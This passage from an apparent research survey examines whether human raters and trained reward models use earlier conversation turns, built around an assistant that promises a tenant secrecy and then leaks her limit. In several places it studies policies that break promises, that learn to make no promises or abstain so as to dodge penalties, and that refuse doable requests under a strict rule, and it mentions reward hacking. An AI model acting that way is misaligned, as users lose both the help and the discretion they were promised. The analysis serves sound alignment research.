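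Contradictions that models produce by themselves are harder to agree on. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) reports that when at least one of three workers saw a contradiction in a reply written by a person, the other two also saw it in 78.4% of cases. For replies written by models, the figure was 30.4%. In one example, a speaker reports a promising interview that day and then explains that it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". The two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same interview.

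The tenant's leak resembles the deliberately written contradictions. The assistant said it would not tell the landlord a number and then told him. A rater who has both messages in mind has little to interpret. The three hints that gradually weaken her position are more like the interview. Raters may therefore notice plain breaches more than 44% of the time and gradual disloyalty less than 44% of the time, but nobody has tested either.

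Earlier faults in a conversation make later ones harder to judge. *Soda-Eval* (2024) had people check problems that GPT-4 had found in chatbot dialogues, but gave them only the first faulty reply in each dialogue, because annotators had difficulty with a reply when earlier replies also had problems. Even so, kappa was only 0.359. These annotators would not have been given a leak at the ninth turn if an earlier reply was already faulty.

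### What long conversations do to raters

Raters take longer and make more mistakes when the history is long. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four annotators each work out what a customer currently wanted in 288 conversations. This is similar to keeping track of a promise, because customers add, change and drop wishes as they talk, and an annotator who remembers only the first version gets the answer wrong.

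Annotators who read the full dialogue took 4.08 hours on average, or about 51 seconds per conversation, and got 73.42% of the answers exactly right. When they read only the last exchange and a list of the customer's earlier wishes, they took 2.92 hours and got 84.37% right.

A developer could give preference raters such a list, including the assistant's promises. But the list in this study was correct by construction, because a language model chose the customer's wishes before the dialogue was written. For a real conversation, someone has to write the list, and if they leave out a promise, they hide it from every rater.

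Researchers often shorten conversations to reduce the burden on raters. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare 210 pairs of maths tutoring sessions, one led by a person and one by an AI system. The AI sessions ran to as many as 60 turns. In internal tests, people took much longer to compare longer sessions because they kept going back and forth between the two dialogues. The researchers therefore cut every session to five turns, arguing that the first few turns usually set the tone.

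That is a sensible choice for judging empathy or engagement. It would not work for judging whether promises are kept, because a session that stops at the fifth turn can include a promise made at the second turn but not its breach at the seventh.

Raters who hold the conversation themselves also keep it short. In Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues' *AttuneBench* (2026), eleven people talked with chatbots about topics such as money and friendship. They then annotated every turn by answering at least ten yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour, writing the reply they would have liked, and comparing three versions of the reply. Conversations had to last at least five exchanges, and only 38 of the 200 went beyond six. Lubrano and colleagues attribute this to the work each extra turn created.

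Ordinary preference labelling is lighter than this, but the tendency is the same, and it affects which promises get into the data. A promise that comes due after a dozen turns will rarely appear in conversations that people end after six.

### Raters who took part and raters who only read

Most of the raters discussed so far read other people's conversations. The workers who produced Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data chose between replies in their own conversations.

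The difference should matter for promises. A worker who asked an assistant to keep a secret four messages ago doesn't have to find that request in a transcript, because they wrote it and read the assistant's promise in reply. An outsider reads both for the first time, along with the rest of the conversation.

But the people Bai and colleagues paid to talk to a model did not necessarily have anything at stake. A worker who makes up a problem with a landlord loses nothing if the landlord learns the limit. The project selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, not for how well they judged replies, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, though they could have checked them with a click.

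The available comparisons don't show a clear advantage for participants. Anthropic's researchers, reading as outsiders, agreed with the workers' choices about 63% of the time on roughly 320 samples. The raters in the mouse-tracking study matched the original workers' choices 59% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (about 62% of pairs). But most of these conversations were everyday requests in which nobody had to remember anything, so an advantage that appears only when a promise is at issue would barely affect the averages.

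*AttuneBench* included a small test on more personal conversations. Three outsiders read seven full transcripts and predicted which replies the participants had preferred. They were right in 50%, 63% and 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. One of the three had been the participant in one of the conversations and, weeks later, matched their own earlier choices only 60% of the time. Some of the disagreement between outsiders and participants may therefore come from participants' own choices changing over time, although one person and one conversation are too little evidence to establish this.

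Outsiders were particularly bad at identifying what the participant had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the participants' own by 7% to 19%, though that may be because the outsiders ticked too few options. The tenant's wish is easier to identify because she typed it. When a user never states what she wants, only she can rate the reply correctly.

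### Raters without a settled view

A rater who notices a breach may still have no firm opinion about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that many preference labels do not express a preference. People asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers, because they had no opinion but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a "90% survival rate" appeals to them more than the equivalent "10% mortality rate".

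Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback to find out whether rater inconsistency matters for AI training data. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, whereas random carelessness would tend to average out.

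They concede that when two replies clearly differ in quality, raters' choices probably reflect stable preferences. An open breach of an explicit promise should be one of these cases. Most people who have both messages in mind would not need to invent an opinion on whether the assistant should have told the landlord.

The disputed cancellations described earlier, by the flatmate and by the angry tenant at midnight, are different because many raters will never have thought about who can cancel a promise. Their answers may depend on which consideration comes to mind first, in which case the reward model would learn an average of first reactions.

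Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated later in different words or a different order. These checks can identify people who answer at random, but only the history edit test would find a rater who always picks the warmer message, because that rater answers consistently without ever using the history.

A stable preference may also be about the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean "gives the landlord something to work with" could notice and remember the promise and still choose A, because the instructions asked for the more helpful message and A is more helpful in that sense.

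### Asking about the promise directly

Some of these problems come from the question that raters get. Finch and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of asking. They found statistically significant differences between five of the six possible pairs of chatbots when raters marked self-contradictions message by message, but between only one pair when raters saw two whole conversations and said which chatbot was more consistent. Both methods used the same number of conversations per chatbot.

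*AttuneBench* supports the same conclusion. When its three outside raters answered yes-or-no questions about how the participant would have liked the chatbot to behave, kappa between pairs of raters was between 0.38 and 0.51. When they picked the reply the participant would prefer, kappa was between −0.02 and 0.23, where zero means agreement no better than chance.

Reminding raters of the relevant earlier turn may also help. When Siro and colleagues gave raters no dialogue except the user's first stated request, kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full dialogue. GPT-4's summaries helped less, at 0.60 and 0.63, and raters complained that they did not convey the user's feelings. The first request worked well partly because people looking for a film tend to want the same thing throughout. In the tenant's case, a reminder that included the promise but omitted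 the later release would lead raters to mark down a reply unfairly.

A developer could add direct questions to the usual comparison, asking raters whether either reply goes against something the assistant had agreed to earlier and whether that agreement still held. This would take longer. Finch and colleagues' raters took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply the full set of message-by-message labels, of which contradictions were a small part, and 4.4 minutes to compare two whole conversations. Direct questions also cover only what the developer thought to ask. Raters who check for broken promises could still miss the problem with a message that keeps the secret but tells the landlord how much the tenant would hate to move.

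## How much trained reward models use the history they are given

Even if raters remember the tenant's promise and pick the discreet reply, the trained reward model could still score replies mostly in isolation. Researchers have tested for this by deleting or editing parts of the history.

### Deleting the history

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. They then deleted the history step by step from the beginning, keeping the reply, and measured how often the model still agreed with the human choice.

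| Share of the history deleted | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Deleting half the history barely lowered the model's accuracy, and deleting 90% lowered it by 3.5 points. Guessing would give 50%, so even then the model kept more than four fifths of its advantage over chance. Dou and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut and relied mainly on the reply.

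The last tenth of the history did matter, because cutting the history further, to 3%, lost another 6.6 points. Histories in this dataset are short, averaging 84 words in the sample that de Langis and colleagues took from its helpfulness part, so a tenth is about eight words, usually the end of the user's latest request. The model's choices depended on that request and very little on anything before it.

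Dou and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. When the model computed its score, between 60% and 89% of the attention went to the markers around the history, depending on the layer. No fifth of the history got more than 7%. This is weaker evidence than the deletions. Together, the five parts of the history got about as much attention as the reply at every depth, and often more. The reply's tokens can also carry information that earlier layers mixed in from the conversation, so low attention to a promise doesn't show that it had no effect on the score.

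### What a small loss can mean

A reward model may lose little accuracy under deletion because it doesn't use the early turns, or because the early turns seldom decide which reply is better. The loss is

loss = (share of comparisons that the deleted text decides) × (accuracy on them with the text − accuracy without it)

Deleting text from the history can lower accuracy by the same amount for a reward model that uses the history well and one that barely uses it. Suppose the better response depends on the deleted text in 9% of comparisons, and a model gets 89% of those right with the text and 50% without it. Deletion then lowers overall accuracy by 0.09 × 39, or 3.5 points. If the better response instead depends on the text in half of all comparisons, and a model gets 57% of those right with the text and 50% without it, deletion also lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points.

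Models can often answer later turns of real conversations well with little of the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had four language models answer later turns of logged chats with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 compared the answers. The answers were often as good with only the last exchange as with the full history, but they were clearly worse with no history. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns in these chats make sense without the earlier turns.

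Their results fit both explanations of Dou and colleagues' curve. If few comparisons depend on early turns, a good reward model performs almost as well without them, and a model that never learned to use them has only a slightly higher training loss.

Huang and colleagues selected chats about mathematics, coding, science, business, education and creative writing, where people rarely share confidences. GPT-5 judged whether answers were good and stayed on topic, but nobody checked whether they kept earlier promises. In one reduced version, a placeholder replaced every earlier assistant reply while the user's messages stayed, and quality fell only modestly. In the tenant's conversation, the same cut would keep her request for secrecy and delete the assistant's promise.

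Huang and colleagues also found that conversation history can make replies worse. In about 14% of 729 replies, GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer, such as a setting for one plotting method that reappeared in code for another. A reward model that gave more weight to all earlier turns could favour such replies, so reward models need to use the relevant turns and disregard the rest.

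More recent evidence shows that earlier turns affect reward models' scores. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reported that giving seventeen models only the last user message and the final reply, instead of the full conversation, moved the reply's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. But a history offset could move the scores that far without changing how a model ranks replies.

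They also scored each reply under its own prompt and under several wrong ones. The reply's own prompt got the highest score in 94% to 97% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% by guessing. When they replaced every reply with the same stock sentence, the advantage mostly vanished, so the models were matching replies to prompts and not just favouring certain prompts. Reward models clearly use the request, but it is harder to tell how much they use a sentence from six turns earlier, because these tests swap or remove whole prompts.

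### Editing one earlier turn

The history edit test avoids the problem of rare cases because the tester builds cases in which an earlier turn decides the answer. A reward model whose ranking doesn't depend on the edited turn gets one of the two rankings in each case right, so it scores 50% if the tester counts rankings separately. The tester should therefore count a case as passed only when both rankings are correct. Such a model then scores 0%, while random guessing scores 25%.

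Dou and colleagues came close to this test with dialogues they edited by hand. In one, a user asks for laptop recommendations and says early on that he needs the machine for work and browsing. His last message asks for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and the reply lists three gaming machines. The standard reward model gave it a low score of 1.52. When they shortened the last message to a request for a few more laptops, the score rose to 2.36, although the reply was still unsuitable because the user had already said what he needed.

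In the other example, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a reply about meal planning scored 3.06. In an edited version of the conversation, the user is concerned about the environment and ends by asking for ways to reduce environmental impact. The same reply, now beside the point, still scored 2.91.

The laptop case resembles a promise, since the deciding fact was in an earlier turn and the score seemed to depend on whether the last message repeated it. But each example compares the scores of a single reply after two histories, so an offset could account for the rise from 1.52 to 2.36. Scoring a list of office laptops after both versions would have shown whether it did. There are also only two examples, and the researchers chose them to illustrate the fault.

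Dou and colleagues then ran a larger test with two fixed replies. They used a dataset from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, in which each request comes with two contexts that reverse which reply is better. One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay covers vitamins and history if a student is writing for a nutrition class, but sales and the pizza industry if the student is entering a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

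When a change in context reversed the right answer, the reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons switched its preference correctly in only 19% of cases and kept the same favourite in the rest. This is much stronger evidence than the deletion results, because the right answer in every case depends on the context. But it comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the contexts were short descriptions of a situation, unlike the dialogues in its training data.

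A full test would also include edits to the history that should not change the ranking. If the tenant had earlier talked about a broken window instead of the boiler, B should still beat A. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a similar check for replies. It keeps the prompt and the losing reply fixed, rewrites the winning reply to remove features such as formatting, length or a stock phrase, and records how much its lead changes and whether the ranking flips. A flip is a fault in that check, but the ranking should flip after a relevant change to the history. A reward model should pass both kinds of check, since one that reacts strongly to any change in the history would also flip when it shouldn't.

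No published study appears to have run the full test on dialogue, editing one earlier turn while holding two replies fixed, or to have tried it on promises. The test would take little compute, because it needs only the reward model's scores for four texts per case.

### Why the latest turns dominate, and a repair through attention

Dou and colleagues attribute the fault to the training data. They took conversations longer than 300 tokens, cut each history into ten equal parts, and asked GPT-4o whether each part was relevant to judging the two replies. Relevant parts occurred throughout but clustered towards the end, because people mostly reply to what someone has just said. A reward model can therefore predict most of the raters' choices from the last request and the reply, and only a few pairs train it to use anything earlier.

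Much other preference data gives reward models even less training in using conversation history. *MUSIC* describes the widely used Skywork dataset as mostly single-turn pairs. Where raters overlooked an earlier turn, their labels train the model to ignore it too.

To correct this, Dou and colleagues changed how the reward model trains. Their method, AttnRM, again has a language model mark the parts of the history that matter for judging the replies. It then adds two terms to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, one that encourages the model to pay more attention to the marked parts and one that penalizes it for concentrating that attention on a few tokens. Without the second term, the model tended to focus on a few words that were useful only in the training set.

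The new model scored the gaming list at 1.41 after the edited laptop conversation, close to its 1.37 after the original. In the diet example, the score fell from 2.89 to 1.57 once the reply no longer fitted. On four sets of comparisons unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%.

They also trained language models with the old and new reward models and had GPT-4o compare replies to 100 prompts per task. For helpfulness, the model trained with AttnRM won 38, lost 22 and tied 40. For summaries of online posts, it won 62 and lost 29. One would expect the largest gain on summaries, because a summary's quality depends on the whole post.

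The two-point gain in accuracy could reflect a large improvement on comparisons that depend on the history. As with deletion, if those sets contain few such comparisons, improving on them barely moves the average. The 81% figure would be the natural target for improvement, but Dou and colleagues report that test only for the standard model.

For promises, the method depends on the language model that marks the relevant parts. In the tenant's conversation, it would have to mark her request for secrecy, the assistant's promise and any later message releasing the assistant from that promise. If it marked only the promise, the reward model would learn to attend to the promise even after she had cancelled it. Attention also doesn't determine what the reward model concludes, so only the raters' choices can teach it that a promise counts against a leak.

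### Training on cases that reverse

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* trains on the reversals themselves. The researchers fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, built on Mistral, on about 34,000 examples from the training part of their reversal data and from a general preference dataset. The table gives accuracy on held-out cases when the models received the context. In the first two columns, the context was a one-sentence criterion or a description of the user's situation. The last column uses a separate dataset, Multifaceted Bench, where the context is a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot).

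| Model | Criterion | Situation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as designed. The accuracy figures count each ranking separately, but if a is the accuracy, the share of pairs with both rankings right is at least 2a − 1. For descriptions of a situation, the Mistral model therefore got both rankings right in at least 50% of pairs before fine-tuning and at least 92% afterwards.

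The original Mistral model did much better than the 19% that Dou and colleagues found for their model. Reward models evidently differ widely in how much they use context, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

Fine-tuning also helped on data the model was not trained on. The model improved by almost 11 points on the system prompts, which came from a different dataset, and its accuracy on RewardBench without added context rose from 81.8% to 83.8%. The researchers also tried an instruction that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, so lower agreement with the usual preferences was better. After fine-tuning, agreement fell from 50.5% to 29.3% on one dataset, but only from 64.8% to 51.8% on real chatbot comparisons. The fine-tuned model still often failed to reverse its standards when explicitly told to.

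The setup of another experiment is more like a promise, because one piece of information applied to many later choices. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test cases as each of five invented users would, and the reward models' only information about each user was a short profile. The fine-tuned model matched the labels 80.3% of the time, against 70.7% for the original. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 of the user's earlier choices, the fine-tuned model matched 76.2% of the labels.

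The researchers acknowledge that their data are limited because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, they are mostly in English, and each example covers a single turn. The researchers also chose contexts that made the right answer fairly easy to see. In the tenant's chat, by contrast, the promise is one sentence among many about other things, and a later sentence may cancel it. The results show that training can teach a reward model to change its ranking when the context changes, but not how well this works when the model has to find the deciding turn in a long conversation.

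### Long inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues tested reward models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They focused on generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict and an explanation instead of a single number. In a preliminary test of four models on questions about a document and on long reasoning problems, most did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens. All four fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens and never consistently recovered.

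These results overstate the failure in two ways. First, on the broader benchmark, which covers seven kinds of task, nine of the twelve models still beat chance at 4,000 tokens, and one reached 74.9%. Second, poor judgement alone can't explain the scores near zero at greater lengths, because a model that judges at random should be right half the time. Some models stopped giving verdicts in the required format, or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. These faults make them useless as judges of long inputs, but they are different from overlooking a relevant sentence.

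Extending the models' input length with standard techniques improved performance on long inputs but hurt it on short ones. Tang and colleagues therefore built long training examples for which the right verdict was known. They kept only the passages in a long document that mattered for the judgement and had a strong model judge the two responses from this short version. They then put the dropped passages back and kept the verdict. After training on these examples and on ordinary preference data, each model went through another stage that favoured explanations consistent with the verdict.

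The table shows average accuracy on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and on RewardBench, whose inputs are short.

| Model | Long inputs, before | Long inputs, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 30.7% | 58.4% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 62.1% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

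The trained models matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading proprietary model, which got 61.1% on the long inputs. Accuracy near 60% is still poor for a choice between two options. The same data improved reward models that output a number, the kind this dispute is mostly about, by only about two points. Tang and colleagues say this is because these models already did well on the benchmark, leaving little room to improve, and because the training set was small for such models.

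The benchmark's inputs are documents, code, mathematics and similar tasks, where a reply is better if it agrees with a fixed source text. In a conversation, the tenant can release the assistant from its promise, so a good judge has to follow both turns. The data method could still work for conversations. A developer could cut a conversation down to the promise, any release and the final request, have raters compare two replies, and then restore the other turns. The raters would be unlikely to miss the promise, and the reward model would have to find it in the full text.

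### Judging long dialogues

Several of the same researchers later tested dialogue directly in *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which had thirteen language models judge how well an AI system had kept notes on a long conversation. Each judge received the full text, two sets of notes, and the answers each set led to. The worse notes had skipped more than one turn of the dialogue.

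Dialogue was the hardest of the three kinds of task for most of the models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 68.3% of the time on dialogue, compared with 87.1% on notes about long pieces of writing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.1% on dialogue, and the weakest model scored 31.6%, partly because unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. No model scored above 46% on notes from one of the two note-keeping systems when both sets of notes had led to correct answers and differed only in quality.

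That is the situation when an assistant's summary has left out the tenant's request for secrecy but she hasn't yet asked it to write to the landlord. Every answer so far is correct, and the mistake will show only later. The judges did better when the notes had subject tags, such as "personal communication", which suggests that labelling promises might help a reward model too.

Newer models generally did better than older ones of the same size or larger. Qwen3-4B averaged 52.4% across all tasks, compared with 38.2% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so models available now may well do better.

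*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 more recent models on pairs of whole conversations about research papers and company reports. One conversation in each pair had a single flaw planted in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw included contradicting an earlier correct statement and violating an instruction the user had given at the start. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, point to the flawed turn and name the kind of flaw.

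The judges varied widely in ability. Judges and conversation pairs were rated on one scale, like the one used for chess players, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1,197 points above the worst, the open model gpt-oss-20b. On a pair halfway between them in difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro would answer all three parts correctly about 97% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b about 3%. The weaker judges often labelled every kind of flaw as evasion. Claude Opus 4.7, a middling judge, was also tested with four rewritten prompts, but none made it as accurate as an earlier version of the same model.

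GPT-5.5, which generated and checked the conversations, ranked second. When Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other models hardly changed. Judges should therefore not be compared on conversations that one of them wrote.

These were general language models with time to reason, and the flaws concerned documents. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result makes it hard to argue that an automatic judge can't notice a contradiction between two turns. That was a reasonable worry about older judges. Shil and Samui cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-4o handled facts and common sense well but struggled with repetition and self-contradiction. A developer who trains with a cheaper, weaker reward model can't assume it will notice such contradictions.

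*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives an example of a policy misreading a message after training on a reward model that had the conversation in its input. A man tells a counselling assistant that he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had ice cream. The policy trained on the reward model alone praises how he "framed" the image and asks, "What was she like on that first date?", though he hasn't mentioned a first date. The policy trained with the paper's added penalties asks whether the ice cream place was special or a spontaneous choice. A single exchange can't show how the reward model scored either reply, but the misread message was the one directly before the reply.

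### What the defender can claim

The model that still preferred the same response in 81% of reversed cases also read the whole conversation, so the defender's point that the reward model already reads it does not show that the model uses the history. A developer needs evidence about the particular reward model, which the history edit test would provide. Average accuracy on standard comparisons is poor evidence because so few of them depend on an earlier remark.

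If the model fails, the results with reversed contexts suggest a remedy. The developer could collect pairs of conversations that differ only in whether a promise exists or still binds, with the same two replies after both, and include edits that should not change the ranking. This would double the number of comparisons per case, and raters would need to see the turn that determines which reply is better. The developer would also have to keep some kinds of case out of training, such as cancellations by a flatmate or a sister, to check whether the model's rankings depend on the promise or only on familiar wording.

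## What the language model learns from a penalty at the turn of the breach

Suppose the reward model passes the history edit test. After the promise, it scores the leak at −1.0 and the discreet message at 1.4, and after a release from the promise, it scores the message that mentions the limit higher. What the assistant learns from these scores depends on how much of the conversation the policy generates during training.

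### Training on the breach turn alone

In single-turn training, the policy writes only the message to the landlord. With the numbers used earlier, the share of discreet messages rises from 30% to 83%. The defender is right that the penalty falls on the reply that breaks the promise and makes such replies rarer.

The penalty doesn't directly change how the policy answers her earlier request for secrecy. That exchange may also be in the training data, but as a separate item with its own score. In the example, 73% of raters preferred the promise, before anyone knew whether the assistant would keep it. If the starting model promises secrecy half the time, single-turn training raises that share to 73%, and would do so even if the policy later broke every promise. One network writes all the replies, so training against leaks might make it more guarded in general, but the training objective doesn't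 require that.

### Spreading the penalty over a conversation

In multi-turn training, the policy writes both the promise and the message to the landlord, so a breach can count against the promise. How much depends on how the algorithm divides the credit. Training raises or lowers the probability of a reply according to its advantage, the difference between the reward and the average for comparable attempts. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional dialogue, points out that standard GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, based on the final outcome.

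Suppose the policy writes four replies. It promises secrecy, discusses the boiler, discusses the lease and finally writes to the landlord. The first three replies score 1.0 each, and the reward is the mean of all four scores. The conversation earns 0.5 if the last message leaks the limit and 1.1 if it doesn't. If the group's average reward is 0.9, the leaking conversation has an advantage of −0.4, and training makes all four replies less likely, including the useful one about the boiler. Taking the mean also shrinks the difference a leak makes from 2.4 to 0.6.

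Over many conversations, the boiler reply gets undeserved blame about as often as undeserved credit, because it has no effect on whether a leak follows. Blame and credit don't cancel out for the promise, because only a conversation with a promise can incur the larger penalty for breaking one. Training can therefore connect the promise to the penalty, but it may need many conversations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a single advantage for the whole sequence as simple and robust but slow to credit early steps that mattered.

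*MICA* (2026) divides the credit more finely, giving each turn in an emotional support dialogue a mixture of its immediate reward and the rewards from that turn onwards. If only immediate rewards counted, the later penalty would not affect the promise, just as it doesn't in single-turn training. Counting later rewards as well applies part of the penalty to the promise.

### Keeping promises or making none

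A policy that has learned this connection can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by not making any. Let s be the number of points by which the promise outscores the other reply to the request for secrecy, and let k be the chance that the policy is discreet when it writes to the landlord. In the earlier table, a promise makes a leak 1.5 points more costly and leaves the score of the discreet message unchanged. Then

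expected gain from promising = s − 1.5 × (1 − k)

In the example, s is 1.0, so promising pays only if the policy is discreet more than a third of the time. The starting model is discreet 30% of the time, and so multi-turn training at first discourages promises slightly, although raters like them. Once discretion has improved to 83%, promising gains about 0.74 points. If raters had no preference between the two early replies, s would be 0 and promising could never pay. It would only break even for a policy that never leaked. (All these figures assume no history offsets, which comparisons of single replies can't rule out.)

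The formula for the best policy under single-turn training also gives the best policy for this two-turn conversation if we apply it to the last turn and then work backwards. The table assumes that the starting model promises secrecy half the time, that the penalty weight β is 1, and that the single-turn data contain histories with and without the promise.

| Starting model and raters | Promises after single-turn training | Promises after multi-turn training | Limit kept secret after single-turn training | Limit kept secret after multi-turn training |
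|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model leaks 70% of the time, 73% of raters prefer the promise | 73% | 63% | 74% | 71% |
| Model leaks 70% of the time, raters have no preference | 50% | 38% | 67% | 63% |
| Model leaks 95% of the time, 73% of raters prefer the promise | 73% | 46% | 30% | 23% |

In every row, multi-turn training produces fewer promises and more leaks. Leaks increase because the policy makes fewer promises, and a leak without a promise is penalized less. In the last row, the share of conversations with a broken promise falls from 46% to 29%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who tracked only broken promises, but the landlord learns the limit more often.

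The model of the conversation is crude and omits the tenant's response. If the assistant declines to promise, she can keep her limit to herself. Declining is the right answer when the assistant can't keep the promise, as with the message on Friday. But the calculation shows where a developer could intervene. If raters penalized leaking a confidence equally whether or not the assistant had promised to keep it, the extra penalty for promising would disappear, and so would the reason to avoid promising.

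No published experiment appears to have tested whether penalties for broken promises make a policy promise less. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar effect in models trained on puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers and the option to say they didn't know. On one hard puzzle, a model trained without a penalty was right 40.6% of the time and wrong 48.4% of the time. At a penalty of 5, the model abstained on every attempt. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering at those rates has a positive expected reward only when the penalty is below about 0.84, so abstaining was the better choice at a penalty of 5.

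Abstaining is sensible for a puzzle the model can't solve. Promises are different because the policy's reliability also changes during training. If the policy stops promising early, while it still leaks often, it gets little practice at keeping promises and may never become reliable enough for promising to be worthwhile.

Instructions can push models the same way. In the study of empty promises described earlier, Tang and colleagues also gave their four open models a firm rule never to promise a later action they hadn't scheduled. Without tools, the failure rate fell by 40.6 points. With a scheduler, it fell by only 4.4 points, and refusals of requests the models could have carried out rose by 8.8 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, tested with a scheduler but without the rule, refused none of the requests it could carry out and left about 1% of its promises without the tool call they needed, often because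 it asked the user a question before acting. A model can therefore avoid empty promises and still make ones it can keep, but a penalty alone doesn't favour this better solution over making no promises.

### Training on conversations the policy would not have produced

Single-turn training has another problem that scoring promises perfectly would not fix. Its histories come from a dataset, in which another model or an earlier version of the policy usually wrote the assistant turns, but the trained assistant has to continue its own conversations. It might promise secrecy in vaguer words than the dataset does, or hint at the limit while discussing the boiler, and then have to write to the landlord after a history unlike any it trained on.

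Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, identified this problem in preference training for dialogue and proposed a method, REFUEL, to avoid it. The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that history h, it writes two separate replies, a and a′, and continues each conversation to its end. A reward model then scores both complete conversations. Training adjusts the new policy π, relative to the current policy π₀, so that

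(1/η) × [ log( π(a | h) / π₀(a | h) ) − log( π(a′ | h) / π₀(a′ | h) ) ] ≈ R − R′

where R and R′ are the two conversation scores and η controls the size of the update. The reply that led to the better conversation becomes more likely. In the tenant's example, if a promises secrecy and a′ doesn't, the promise gains 1.0 when the policy is discreet in both continuations. If it leaks after the promise and is discreet without one, the promise loses 1.4. REFUEL therefore trains the policy on its own histories and also lets a later breach affect the promise.

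Gao and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B to play the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's replies beat the starting model's on 500 test conversations. The table compares REFUEL with three versions of their earlier single-turn algorithm, which uses the same update rule.

| Where the histories come from | What training optimises | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
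|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Policy's own conversations | Last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Replies at any turn, judged by the finished conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Policy's own conversations (REFUEL) | Replies at any turn, judged by the finished conversation | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

The usual setup, with dataset histories and only the last reply trained, did best at the first turn, but by the fifth turn its replies were no better than the starting model's. Using the policy's own histories or training on more than the last reply each helped at the fifth turn, and the policy's own histories helped more. With 500 conversations, differences of two or three points could be chance, but the 11-point gap at turn five is too large for that. When the user's questions came from a fixed list in Anthropic's dialogue data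 instead of a simulated user, REFUEL's lead was smaller, at 82.8% against 79.6%.

Later work tried to measure how serious the mismatch is. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far the average total reward of a trained policy can differ from that of the policy that wrote the dataset. If the two policies differ by ε at every turn of an H-turn conversation, and no single reward exceeds R_max, the limit is

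R_max × ε × H(H + 1) / 2

The multiplier is 10 for a four-turn conversation and 78 for a twelve-turn one. It grows faster than the conversation's length because a difference at an early turn changes the history at every later turn. The limit is the most that could go wrong in a long conversation, and the actual amount may be smaller. It applies equally to a trained policy that is better than the one in the dataset.

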